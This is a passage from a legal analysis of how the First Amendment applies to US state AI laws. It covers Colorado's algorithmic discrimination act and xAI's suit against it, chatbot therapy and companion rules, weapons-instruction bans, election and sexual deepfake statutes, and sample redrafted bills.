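California would have two replies. First, SB 53 requires a summary of assessments the developer has carried out under its own framework, so the developer reports its own conclusions rather than the state's. Second, the risk comes from the product itself, whereas the climate reports concerned outside threats to a company's finances. Courts are more familiar with warnings that a product may injure people than with essays about future climate policy. These replies make the outcome uncertain, but a challenger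 should still attack this part of SB 53 first.

#### Does it matter who receives the report?

xAI distinguishes *Stolfi* on the ground that Oregon's manufacturers report to an agency, while AB 2013 makes developers address the public. LASST answers that Oregon publishes most of what it receives. The difference would matter more if the agency kept the reports confidential, because the developer would not have to deliver a message to its own customers.

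Confidentiality also reduces the risk to trade secrets. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish and requires the state to leave them out of its own public reports. AB 2013 has no such exception, which makes it easier to challenge as a taking.

Reporting to an agency does not by itself make a law constitutional. The reports on children's safety were meant for the attorney general, not the public, and the Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny because the reports had to include opinions. California also cannot defend a confidential report as information for consumers, who will never see it. It has to show that officials need the report to prevent or respond to harm. That should be easy for a report that a model was stolen, and harder for a quarterly opinion about how likely a catastrophe is.

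## Laws that tell a model what it may say

Some states have gone beyond disclosure and require developers to change or withhold particular answers, as the hypothetical chatbot bill on fasting would. States usually argue that such laws regulate how a company designs or uses a product, while companies argue that they regulate content.

Courts have faced the same problem with printed works. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and ate a poisonous species. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable for a defective product, because the readers' complaint was about the information in the book. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, like a compass. A chatbot that tells a forager which mushrooms are safe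 resembles the encyclopedia because it provides information, and it resembles a chart because the forager uses it as a tool.

If someone has to read a model's answers to tell whether a company has broken a law, courts treat that as a sign that the law is content-based. This rough test separates a ban on harmful advice from a one-hour limit on use, which an inspector could check with a clock.

### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

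Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, covered AI systems that make or substantially influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, an apartment or a loan. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination." The law defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. Because the definition included impact, it could cover a lender that didn't mean to discriminate but whose software rejected a much larger share of applicants from one group. Each violation could cost up to $20,000.

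xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect. xAI's complaint argues that building a model is expressive, and illustrates this with basketball. A developer in Oklahoma City could choose training data that leads its model to name the local star, Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, as the best player instead of Denver's Nikola Jokić. xAI says it designs Grok to be "maximally truth-seeking," and that Colorado would make it adopt the state's view of fairness instead. One published method of reducing bias, for example, adds "she worked as an engineer" to training data that contains "he worked as an engineer."

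The company's best argument for viewpoint discrimination is that SB 24-205 did not count using a system solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers as discrimination if the purpose was to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." The law therefore treated some disparities as discrimination and permitted others, much as the law in *Chiles v. Salazar* barred one kind of counseling and expressly allowed its opposite. But Colorado's counseling law distinguished between things a counselor might say, while the AI exemption turned on what an employer did, such as advertising a job more widely.

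#### Is a hiring decision speech?

The main reply to xAI is that the law governed decisions about jobs, housing and credit, which are conduct even when announced in words. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only." The ban restricts those words only because it prohibits the discrimination.

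This reply works well for a bank that rejects everyone whom its software scores below 50. The state can prove a violation by comparing who got loans, and the bank has not expressed an opinion. The reply works less well for the company that built a general-purpose model. SB 24-205 applied when a customer used "any content" from the model as a basis for a decision. That content could include interview questions or a summary of a writing sample. xAI gives the example of a judge who uses AI to make a spreadsheet of clerkship applicants' schools and grades. To reduce the risk of a biased decision later, the developer might have to change its model's outputs for every user.

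The difference between regulating how a model is used and regulating the content of its output is real here, but SB 24-205 imposed both kinds of duty. A law that applied only to the employer or lender would have been much safer constitutionally. Even then, a state would have to explain why software's advice is not speech, since in September 2026 a New York judge treated rent recommendations as commercial speech.

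#### The vagueness claim

xAI also called the law vague. It asked how far back "historical discrimination" goes, and whether it includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the nineteenth century. It objected that the law did not define "reasonable care" and left the attorney general both to write the rules and to enforce them.

Most of this claim looks weak. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary negligence standard, the word "unlawful" tied the definition to existing civil rights law, and rules from the attorney general could have answered some of xAI's questions. The exemption was harder to interpret, since neither "diversity" nor "historical discrimination" has a settled meaning. The phrase "any content" was also a problem, but mostly because it was so broad.

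#### The Justice Department's argument

The federal government joined the suit on xAI's side on April 24. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the Trump administration's first move in court against state regulation of AI. The government relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection guarantee instead of the First Amendment, so its argument does not depend on whether building a model is speech.

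According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), the government argues that the Act's liability for unintended disparities compels discrimination, because developers will adjust their models by race or sex to even out the results. It also argues that the Act's diversity exemption authorizes intentional discrimination.

The first part would threaten much more than AI laws, because federal housing and employment laws also impose liability for some unintended disparities. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act imposes such liability, though it warned that using racial quotas to avoid it would raise serious constitutional questions. The second part targets Colorado's text more precisely. Its weakness is that an exemption from one statute does not make discrimination legal under the others. A developer that used race to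 choose whom to hire would still be subject to federal employment law.

#### How Colorado rewrote the law

Colorado repealed the law before it took effect, so no court decided these questions. Governor Jared Polis, who had criticized the original for regulating results regardless of intent, signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It applies when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions, and it relies on documentation, notices and rights for the people affected (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Developers no longer have to report known risks of discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days. The law also voids contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's own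 discriminatory use of such tools (Holland & Knight, 2026).

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its real-world outcomes, which the conduct argument also supports. Civil rights laws still apply to a company that discriminates with software, but Colorado no longer requires developers to make their models' answers fairer. The remaining duties mostly compel disclosure, which is easier to defend when the facts concern the developer's own product.

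xAI's suit is still open, although EPIC notes that the rewrite may have made some or all of its claims moot. Under an order of April 27, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction. Until two weeks after the court rules on that request, the attorney general may not enforce the old law or its replacement. The docket showed no such request by mid-November. The rules were still only proposals in late October, when business groups asked for more time to comply, Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported. SB 26-189 is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but enforcement may start later.

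#### The executive order against state AI laws

President Trump had criticized Colorado's law in a December 11, 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (The White House, 2025), which said the law might force models "to produce false results" to avoid disparities between groups. The order created a task force to sue states and told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, including any that make models alter truthful outputs or that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. It also threatened some states' federal broadband funding. A president cannot invalidate state laws alone, and courts will decide for themselves which disclosures are unconstitutional. The order's idea of a "truthful output" is also hard to apply to decisions about people. A model may correctly report that past borrowers from one neighborhood defaulted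 more often, but its prediction that a particular applicant will default is not yet true or false. In July 2026, a new federal proposal still singled out Colorado's law, even though the state had repealed it, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

### Therapy from a chatbot

*Chiles* subjected Colorado's one-sided counseling law to strict scrutiny. The case matters to AI because a therapy chatbot, like Kaley Chiles, treats people only by talking. The Daily Signal's *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar* points out that Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion does not cover surgery, physical treatment or medication. According to a critical post on the Oxford Human Rights Hub, a therapist's words are part of the care, so a rule about them burdens speech only incidentally. If the Court had accepted that view, states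 could regulate a chatbot's advice much as they regulate a treatment.

After *Chiles*, a state could not easily let chatbots affirm a teenager's gender identity while forbidding them to question it, or the reverse. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, enacted in August 2025, instead lets only licensed professionals provide therapy and forbids companies to offer it through AI. Licensed therapists may use AI for support, but may not let it talk to clients as a therapist or write treatment plans without a professional's review. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

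The Illinois law does not discriminate by viewpoint, because it bars chatbots from providing therapy regardless of what they recommend. Justice Kagan's concurrence left open whether courts should relax the test for viewpoint-neutral rules about counseling like this one. Illinois can also argue that it is regulating who may practice a profession, as states have long done, and that a chatbot cannot be trained, examined or disciplined like a therapist.

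Before *Chiles*, appeals courts disagreed about similar rules on advice. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit let Florida require Heather Del Castillo, a health coach who sold personalized diet advice, to have a dietitian's license, because it saw the rule as regulating professional conduct. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled for Ronald Hines, a Texas veterinarian who advised pet owners online. Texas required him to examine an animal in person first, and the court held that this restricted his speech and failed even intermediate scrutiny. *Chiles* makes the Fifth Circuit's approach more persuasive for services that consist only of words.

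The Illinois law is easiest to defend when applied to a company that advertises an "AI therapist," because the state can regulate what the company claims to sell. It is hardest to defend when applied to a general-purpose chatbot, which might give advice that a friend or a self-help book could lawfully give. For example, if a woman says she hasn't slept since her divorce, the chatbot might suggest that she write down her worries before bed. An inspector would have to read the conversation to decide whether it was therapy or sympathy, so the law would restrict speech even if the state called it a limit on products.

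The rule on treatment plans differs because it lets a therapist use the same words once she has reviewed them. It therefore governs a professional's reliance on software, not the advice itself. In 2025, California adopted another narrow rule, which bars AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. That rule targets a false claim about the service and still allows the system to discuss sleep or grief.

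### Companion chatbots and children

States that restrict what chatbots say to children have to contend with *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). In that case, the Supreme Court voted 7–2 to strike down a California law that banned selling or renting violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that American law had no tradition of keeping depictions of violence from children, who have long read about Hansel and Gretel baking their captor in an oven. He also rejected the argument that games are different because players take part in the story, since choose-your-own-adventure books had let readers do that for decades.

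California's evidence was weak as well. Its studies showed at best a correlation between violent games and small effects on children, and the state's own expert had found similar effects from cartoons. Most stores already followed the industry's age ratings, so the law would have added only modest protection. But two of the seven justices who voted against the law did so only because it was vague. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for them, warned against assuming that a new technology is the same as an older one.

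States have a better case for regulating companion chatbots than they had for regulating violent video games. A game shows violence to everyone who plays it, whereas a chatbot can learn that a particular child is in despair and respond to that child. The state may also have a record of the conversation, which is good evidence of what the chatbot said but does not prove that the words caused an injury. A state facing strict scrutiny would need evidence of how often chatbots harm children and whether they help others who have nobody to talk to, which such a record cannot provide.

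Courts distinguish between kinds of speech even when the danger is obvious. William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse in Minnesota, posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people to kill themselves. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state could punish him for assisting a suicide but not for "advising" or "encouraging" one, because a ban on advising or encouraging also covered general discussion of suicide. A chatbot law that forbids all content about suicide could likewise cover a summary of *Romeo and Juliet*. A law against urging a user who has expressed suicidal thoughts to act on them would be far narrower.

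California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, contains both kinds of rule. Besides giving the notices already described, an operator must maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, for users of any age. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The rule for minors is relatively safe from constitutional challenge, because *Paxton* confirms that states may keep from children what is obscene for them, and inviting a child to have sex has little claim to First Amendment protection. The suicide rule is more open to challenge if courts read "content" broadly, but less so if an operator can comply by referring users to a crisis line.

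A stricter bill, AB 1064, would have barred companion chatbots for children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of certain behavior. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he feared that it would end up keeping minors off chatbots altogether. The table applies the inspector's test to four of the bill's restrictions.

| Restriction in AB 1064 | Can an inspector check it without reading the answers? | Likely treatment in court |
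|---|---|---|
| No sexually explicit conversation | No | Valid for material obscene for minors; strict scrutiny for the rest |
| No encouragement of self-harm | No | Probably strict scrutiny, with a better chance if limited to urging a particular child |
| No putting agreement with the child ahead of accuracy or safety | Not entirely | Worded as a design rule, but someone must decide which answers are accurate |
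| No putting engagement ahead of the required safety rules | Partly, from training goals and company records | Better chance of intermediate scrutiny, unless the safety rules are themselves about content |

A design rule can still restrict speech. A one-hour daily limit on chatbot use would apply regardless of content, as would a one-hour limit on reading novels, but the state would have to justify either. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California rule that hid "like" counts from minors by default, although legislators had presented the setting as a design feature. For chatbots, the design rules most likely to survive a constitutional challenge are those on repeated notifications, simulated pleas not to log off, and rewards for daily use. Only the rule on pleas would depend on what the chatbot says, and it could target a sales tactic rather than an idea.

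As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a First Amendment challenge to a state's content limits on companion chatbots. The issue may first arise in suits for harm under general laws. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2026 over ChatGPT. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the suit to give other plaintiffs a model to follow and to show legislators which problems they might address. Suing under a general law does not avoid the First Amendment, because *New York Times v. Sullivan* treated a damages award for speech as a restriction by the state. If Florida seeks damages for what ChatGPT said, a court will have to decide whether the words were protected, but if it proves that OpenAI misled parents about safety, the case will concern the company's own advertising.

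### Instructions for weapons and crime

A state has its strongest reason to restrict a model's answers when they could help someone kill, but the incitement test is poorly suited to such answers. The test comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had told a rally that the group might take revenge against the government. It lets a state punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is directed to inciting imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Instructions for making a weapon need not urge anyone to do anything, and a reader may not act on them for months, so the lawless action is rarely imminent.

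*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) supplies a better rule for instructions. Paladin had published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and James Perry followed it when he murdered three people in Maryland. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting. The Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit, because deliberately helping a criminal through speech is not abstract advocacy. But Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book and that it had assisted Perry. Few publishers would concede that. The case settled before trial.

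A federal statute passed two years later has a similar limit. It criminalizes teaching someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction only if the teacher intends the lesson to further a violent federal crime or knows that the student plans one.

These rules are hard to apply to a developer. A user may tell a chatbot exactly what he plans to do, but the developer's employees might not see the message until after the crime. The model's response is not evidence that any of them wanted to help. A state could still punish the user, and it might hold the developer liable if the developer learned that its model was helping a particular attacker and did nothing. But the state could not rely on *Rice* to punish a developer for every dangerous answer.

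The state might instead require developers to prevent such answers. *United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the closest precedent for stopping technical information before anyone can read it. The government sued a magazine that planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had written from unclassified sources and interviews. Courts strongly disfavor prior restraints, which are orders or licensing rules that block speech in advance. Judge Robert Warren blocked the article anyway, because wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine published the article.

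The case gives a state some support for restricting the most dangerous technical details, but the ruling came from one trial judge and no higher court reviewed it. The case also shows how hard it is to suppress facts that others can find. A developer could argue the same about an answer assembled from public papers. The state could reply that a model that explains the material patiently and expertly is more useful to an attacker than the papers alone, but it would need tests showing that the model gives real help beyond what a search engine provides.

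A law's form also affects how it can be challenged. If a state required companies to get an official's approval before releasing a model, a challenger could call the requirement a prior restraint and compare it to the old licensing rules for encryption software. A fine imposed after a model gives a forbidden answer is not a prior restraint in the usual sense, although a filter installed to avoid the fine would also block the answer before anyone sees it.

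A ban on expert-level help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people has a reasonable chance of surviving strict scrutiny. The government's interest in preventing those deaths is as compelling as any, and the Supreme Court has upheld a restriction on teaching skills to terrorist groups. To be narrow enough, the law should cover only detailed help that adds substantially to what is publicly available, and should let qualified researchers work on vaccines and defenses. A ban on any answer that "could assist a crime" would very likely fail because it would also cover answers with lawful uses, such as explaining how burglars open locks to a homeowner who wants a better one, or describing poisons to a crime novelist.

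The first ban would be content-based even if the state called it a safety standard, because a filter for weapons questions is designed to withhold certain information. By contrast, a rule that developers must protect their models' weights from theft has nothing to do with what any answer says. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks but does not prescribe their models' answers. States can also regulate the physical steps of making a weapon, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. A challenger would cite such rules as less restrictive alternatives to the ban, and the state would have to show that they leave some routes to a weapon open.

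## Drafting techniques and how they have fared in court

California and Hawaii each persuaded a federal judge that they had a compelling interest in regulating election deepfakes, and Colorado did the same for its social media notices. All three lost because of the means they chose. A legislature can fix that kind of defect, and the rulings give some idea of which fixes courts accept. The table grades the support for each one:

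- Final: a court relied on the technique, or required it, in deciding a case.
- Early: the law survived only a request to block it while the suit continues.
- Commentary: the technique rests on scholars' advice, or on a judge's suggestion about a law nobody has yet tested.

| Technique | Problem it answers | Ruling behind it | Support | What the law stops covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie the ban to an unprotected category or recognized wrong | Strict scrutiny, overbreadth | *Williams* (ban on offers of child sexual abuse material upheld) | Final | Lies that defraud and defame nobody |
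| Require an identifiable person | Overbreadth | *Hotaling* (conviction for altered images upheld) | Final, for children | Faces blended from several people |
| Require realism to a reasonable viewer | Overbreadth, vagueness | *Kohls v. Ellison* (Minnesota's law left in force) | Early | Crude fakes that still humiliate |
| Require lack of consent | Overbreadth | *Austin* (Illinois law upheld) | Final, for real images | Images the person agreed to and now regrets |
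| Require concrete harm | Overbreadth, vagueness | *Jones* (Texas law upheld) | Final, for real images | Fakes caught before they do damage |
| Require scienter | Deterrence of lawful speech | *Counterman* (conviction set aside) | Final | Careless sharing |
| Regulate sharing before generation | Overbreadth, privacy at home | *Casillas* (Minnesota law upheld) | Final, for real images | Private makers and tool companies |
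| Add exceptions for news, art and similar uses | Narrow tailoring | *Casillas* | Final, as one safeguard among several | Abusers who fit an exception |
| Limit disclosures to checkable product facts | Compelled speech | *National Retail Federation* (challenge dismissed) | Final in the trial court, now on appeal | Risks that nobody has measured |
| Send reports to an agency | Compelled speech, trade secrets | *Stolfi* (drug price reports upheld) | Final for the reports; commentary for keeping them secret | Public scrutiny |
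| Limit who may sue, and for how much | Deterrence of lawful speech | *Kohls v. Bonta* (California law struck down); *Gertz* (damages limited) | Commentary on who; final on how much | Victims who cannot afford a lawsuit |
| Build a record on narrower means | Narrow tailoring | *McCullen* (Massachusetts law struck down) | Final that a state needs one; early that one can save a law | Harm done while the state gathers evidence |
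| Add a severability clause | Loss of the whole statute | *Reno* (one term removed, the rest kept) | Final | Whatever the court removes |

Most of the laws that survived combined several of these techniques, and judges rarely said which one was decisive, so a bill that uses only one of them may still fail.

### The elements of a ban

A legislature that ties its ban to an existing category of unprotected speech has to include every element of that category. Congress used only one of the three parts of the *Miller* obscenity test in the second version of § 1466A, and a trial judge held that version overbroad. California argued that AB 2839 resembled the laws on fraud and defamation, but the statute lacked their elements. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California noted that the established exceptions typically require either "specific or tangible harm" or "a material benefit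 to the speaker."

The second option helps drafters because it lets a state punish a lie that makes the liar money without showing that the lie injured anyone. Congress used it in 2013 to replace the law the Supreme Court had struck down in *Alvarez*. The new Stolen Valor Act covers people who falsely claim a medal to get money, property or another tangible benefit, so Alvarez's own boast at the water board would be legal under it.

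Judge Mendez held AB 2839 unconstitutionally vague as well as too broad, because whether a fake is "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's prospects depends on who sees it. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and repel other voters. At oral argument, the state's lawyer took no position on whether the Harris parody that started the case broke the law. A drafter can avoid this vagueness by defining the harm as a result that a jury can check afterward, such as money paid or a vote not cast, but the law then can't apply until somebody has suffered that result.

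Courts have tested the realism element least. Minnesota's election deepfake law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, and it is still in force. But Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the remaining challenger lost because she delayed, so the ruling gives this element little support.

### State of mind after *Counterman*

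In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court decided what a state must prove about a speaker's state of mind before punishing a threat. Billy Counterman had sent a Colorado singer hundreds of Facebook messages over two years, opening new accounts as she repeatedly blocked him. Some messages suggested that he was watching her, and one told her to die. She canceled performances out of fear. A jury convicted him of stalking. Colorado had to prove only that a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening.

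The Court set the conviction aside by seven votes to two. Justice Kagan reasoned that under a purely objective test, people unsure how others will take their words will hold back lawful speech. A state must therefore prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see the messages as threatening violence. She did not require intent, because that would let too many real threats go unpunished. Justice Barrett, dissenting, thought the objective test was enough and pointed out that a private person can win a defamation case by proving negligence.

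*Counterman* concerned threats, so it does not directly govern fake nudes. But people who have to guess whether a picture is lawful may likewise hold back from sharing it. Before *Counterman*, the Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana courts upheld intimate-image laws that cover people who "should have known" there was no consent. A new criminal bill would be safer if it covered only people who knew there was no consent or consciously disregarded a substantial risk that there was none.

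A recklessness standard works there because whether someone consented is a definite fact. The standard did not save Hawaii's Act 191, which required the speaker to be reckless about an undefined risk. Even a well-drafted recklessness rule does not cover a student who forwards a fake nude of a classmate without ever wondering whether she consented, though a jury may not believe that he never wondered.

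### Sharing, and the trouble with exceptions

The five state rulings that upheld intimate-image laws all concerned sharing the images. No court appears to have upheld a ban on generating a sexual image of an adult, and *Anderegg* protected possessing even obscene virtual images of minors at home. The ACLU of Minnesota supported an early version of the state's nudification ban but opposed the final law. According to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), the group believes the First Amendment protects creating the technology, but it wants victims to have remedies like those in defamation law.

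Exceptions narrow a law, but they can also make it discriminatory. California and Hawaii both gave broadcasters better terms than ordinary speakers, and courts counted that against both laws. Defining an exception by what someone is doing is safer than defining it by who they are. For example, an exception for "reporting on a public event" protects a television station and also a blogger, whom an exception for "a licensed broadcaster" would leave out.

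An exception for art also needs careful drafting. The exemption for works of "serious" value didn't save the animal cruelty statute in *Stevens*, because speech can be protected without being serious. An exception for parody requires an official to decide what counts as parody. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute says California's legislature removed a satire exemption from AB 2839 and replaced it with the label requirement that Mendez later struck down. Montana kept its exemption, but its regulator still investigated satirical mailers for months. A law that covers only people who intend to deceive excludes most parody without an exception.

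Courts have not examined exceptions for research and safety testing in a comparable way. These exceptions have a good practical basis, because a developer can hardly check that a filter blocks nude images without trying to make its model produce one. The exception should cover only images that are not shared outside the testing, so that it does not protect someone who publishes a fake nude and claims it was research.

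### Disclosures and reports

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, connect the disclosure to a product, and avoid making a company adopt the government's view of a contested issue. They also suggest that judges may be more suspicious of statements implying that a product is harmful than of statements explaining how it works. This distinction explains later rulings against cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, better than it explains the Ninth Circuit's 2019 decision to uphold a city's notice about radiation from phones carried in a pocket.

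Sending a report to an agency instead of the public helps protect trade secrets, but it does not change whether the report contains opinions or facts. California's requirement for reports on risks to children failed in court even though the reports were meant for the attorney general.

### Who may sue, and for how much

Mendez thought that letting almost anyone sue under AB 2839, even over a repost, risked malicious lawsuits. He suggested limiting suits to candidates who were actually harmed, but no court has yet upheld an AI law because it had such a limit. The limit is clearly needed, though. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute reports that political opponents filed the complaints against the satirical mailers in Montana.

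The case law on damages is firmer. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a private person who proves only negligence in a defamation case may recover actual losses but not punitive or presumed damages. It later limited that rule to speech on matters of public concern. A deepfake law that covers such speech and awards a fixed sum for each image should therefore require at least recklessness. Large awards to people the speech injured can still stand, as the $300,000 award in *Boland* did.

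### A record of narrower means

Legislative findings that deepfakes are dangerous help a state prove its interest, but they do little to show that a less restrictive law would not work. The Montana Legislature stated in its bill that a fabricated recording may "irreparably" taint a voter's opinion of a candidate. The court accepted that the state had a compelling interest but still blocked enforcement against the challengers.

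The standard comes from *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), in which the Supreme Court struck down 35-foot buffer zones around Massachusetts abortion clinics. A state must show that the alternatives would fail, "not simply that the chosen route is easier." Massachusetts already had laws against blocking clinic entrances, but could not name one prosecution under them in at least 17 years.

A state that wants to restrict deepfakes could first spend one election enforcing its existing impersonation and voter-suppression laws, paying for fact-checks, and measuring how many people who saw a fake also saw the correction before voting. If few did, the state would have the evidence that California lacked. No AI speech law appears to have survived because of such evidence, though the Ninth Circuit credited studies when it allowed California to require companies to report their own emissions. Voters would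 also go without the new law during that election.

### Severability clauses

A severability clause asks a court to remove the invalid part of a statute and keep the rest. In *Reno*, the Supreme Court deleted the words "or indecent" from one provision and left its ban on obscene messages in force. The statute had a severability clause, and its text listed "obscene" and "indecent" as separate terms. But the Court refused to rewrite the rest of the law to make it valid.

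AB 2839 also had a severability clause, but it did not change the outcome. California law allows a court to sever part of a statute only if the rest is coherent and complete and the legislature would have wanted it on its own. Judge Mendez found that the parts the state hoped to save would still be unconstitutional because they singled out parody and candidates' fakes of themselves for labeling.

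A severability clause works best when each duty has its own section and definitions. If a ban on sharing, a label rule and a duty on platforms all depend on the same phrase, such as "materially deceptive media," a ruling against the phrase defeats all three. Courts can keep part of a law in force when its provisions stand alone. In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted part of the block on California's online child-safety law, finding that NetChoice had not shown it was likely to defeat the age-estimation requirement, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026).

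### Vermont's S.23

Vermont's legislature had a chance to apply these lessons to its own election deepfake bill, S.23, which seven senators introduced in January 2025. According to the calendar in the Vermont General Assembly's *S.23 (Act 75)* (2026), committees took up the bill on 29 days and heard from broadcasters, the attorney general's office, Public Citizen and the ACLU of Vermont, among others. The final *Kohls v. Bonta* opinion was available when the Senate's government operations committee returned to the bill in January 2026. A conference committee finished its work on February 4, and the governor signed the bill on March 5.

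The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (2025) contains the bill's successive versions, and the 2026 document of the same title is the enacted text. Both require a label on certain synthetic media during the 90 days before an election.

| Provision | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | The person "knows or should have known" that the media is deceptive | The person "knows" |
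| Harm | An intent to injure a candidate's reputation, influence the outcome or otherwise deceive a voter | The media "injures the reputation" of a candidate, or shows someone trying to "unduly influence" an election with "materially false information" |
| Falsity | It shows something that did not occur, or gives a fundamentally different impression from the original | No express requirement for media about candidates |
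| Size of label | At least as large as the largest other text | "Easily readable by the average viewer" |
| Wording of label | Software created or manipulated the media | It also "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur" |
| Satire | Exempt, with no label | The same |
| Private suits | A misrepresented candidate may seek a court order | The same |
| Investigations | None specified | Prosecutors may demand documents and sworn answers |

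Some of these changes follow *Kohls* closely. The knowledge requirement is stricter, and the label no longer has to match the largest text on screen. Vermont had already avoided two of California's mistakes by exempting unlabeled satire and limiting private suits to the candidates shown. *Kohls* does not explain every change, since the House was already working on amendments in May 2025, three months before Mendez's final ruling.

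Vermont's S.23 still has other problems. Its candidate provision still applies only to media that injures a reputation, the kind of one-sidedness that Mendez had called viewpoint discrimination. Six months after Vermont's governor signed the bill, a judge held that Montana's label requirement for "negative political ads" was likely unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). S.23 also leaves "unduly influence" undefined and, like California's law, requires repeated spoken labels on audio fakes.

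The new definition may also have created a problem that the first draft didn't have. Suppose someone brightens a genuine video of a candidate insulting a waiter. Software has manipulated the video, which looks realistic and injures the candidate's reputation, so a literal reading of the law requires a label saying that the insult never happened. A court would probably avoid that result by relying on the words "deceptive and fraudulent" in the term being defined, but the legislature could have avoided it by keeping its original language about falsity.

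*S.23, An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections*, by VPIRG, a Vermont advocacy group that backed the bill, argues that "disclosure is not censorship." That is a reasonable defense of the policy, since a labeled fake remains legal. But courts usually apply strict scrutiny to compelled labels outside advertising, too. S.23 is better drafted than AB 2839, but a challenge to the part about candidates would have a good chance of succeeding. No court appears to have ruled on S.23.

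### Three bills, before and after

The bills below are invented. Each redraft gives up some coverage to improve the law's chances in court.

#### A sexual deepfake ban

| Before | After | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "No person may make, keep or share" | "No person may share with anyone else" | *Anderegg* protected possession at home; *Casillas* upheld a law on sharing |
| "a sexual image produced with artificial intelligence" | "a realistic image, made or altered with software, that shows an identifiable adult in sexual conduct or exposes a body part listed in the TAKE IT DOWN Act," | *Stevens* struck down a ban that covered too many lawful depictions |
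| "that the person should know is offensive." | "knowing that the adult did not consent, or consciously disregarding a substantial risk of that," | *Counterman* required recklessness for threats |
| No requirement of harm | "if sharing it would cause a reasonable person in the adult's position serious distress or financial loss." | *VanBuren* upheld a law with a similar limit |
| "Licensed news organizations are exempt." | "This section does not apply to images on matters of public concern, or to sharing needed for a police report, medical care or a safety test." | *Kohls v. Bonta* rejected a law that favored some speakers; *Casillas* upheld one with exemptions based on use |
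| "Anyone may sue for $100,000 per image." | "The adult shown may sue for actual damages or $5,000, whichever is greater." | *Kohls v. Bonta* criticized suits by people who suffered no harm |

The $5,000 minimum should be consistent with *Gertz* because the redraft requires at least recklessness. The exception for matters of public concern is a risk for politicians, who may have to argue that a fake nude of them falls outside it.

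The redraft doesn't cover a man who generates a nude picture of a coworker, keeps it on his phone and tells her he has it. Extortion laws may apply if he demands something in return for not sharing it, but if he makes no demand, she may have no remedy under this bill.

#### An election deepfake law

| Before | After | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "During an election year, no person may publish" | "No person may publish or send" | Hawaii's long ban on political content failed; a ban on lies about voting procedure needs no fixed season |
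| "deceptive AI content that could affect the vote." | "a false statement about when, where or how to vote, or about who may vote," | *Mansky* said states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about these rules |
| No required state of mind | "knowing that it is false and intending to stop someone from casting a valid vote." | *Alvarez* protected some deliberate lies, so the bill also requires an intended harm |
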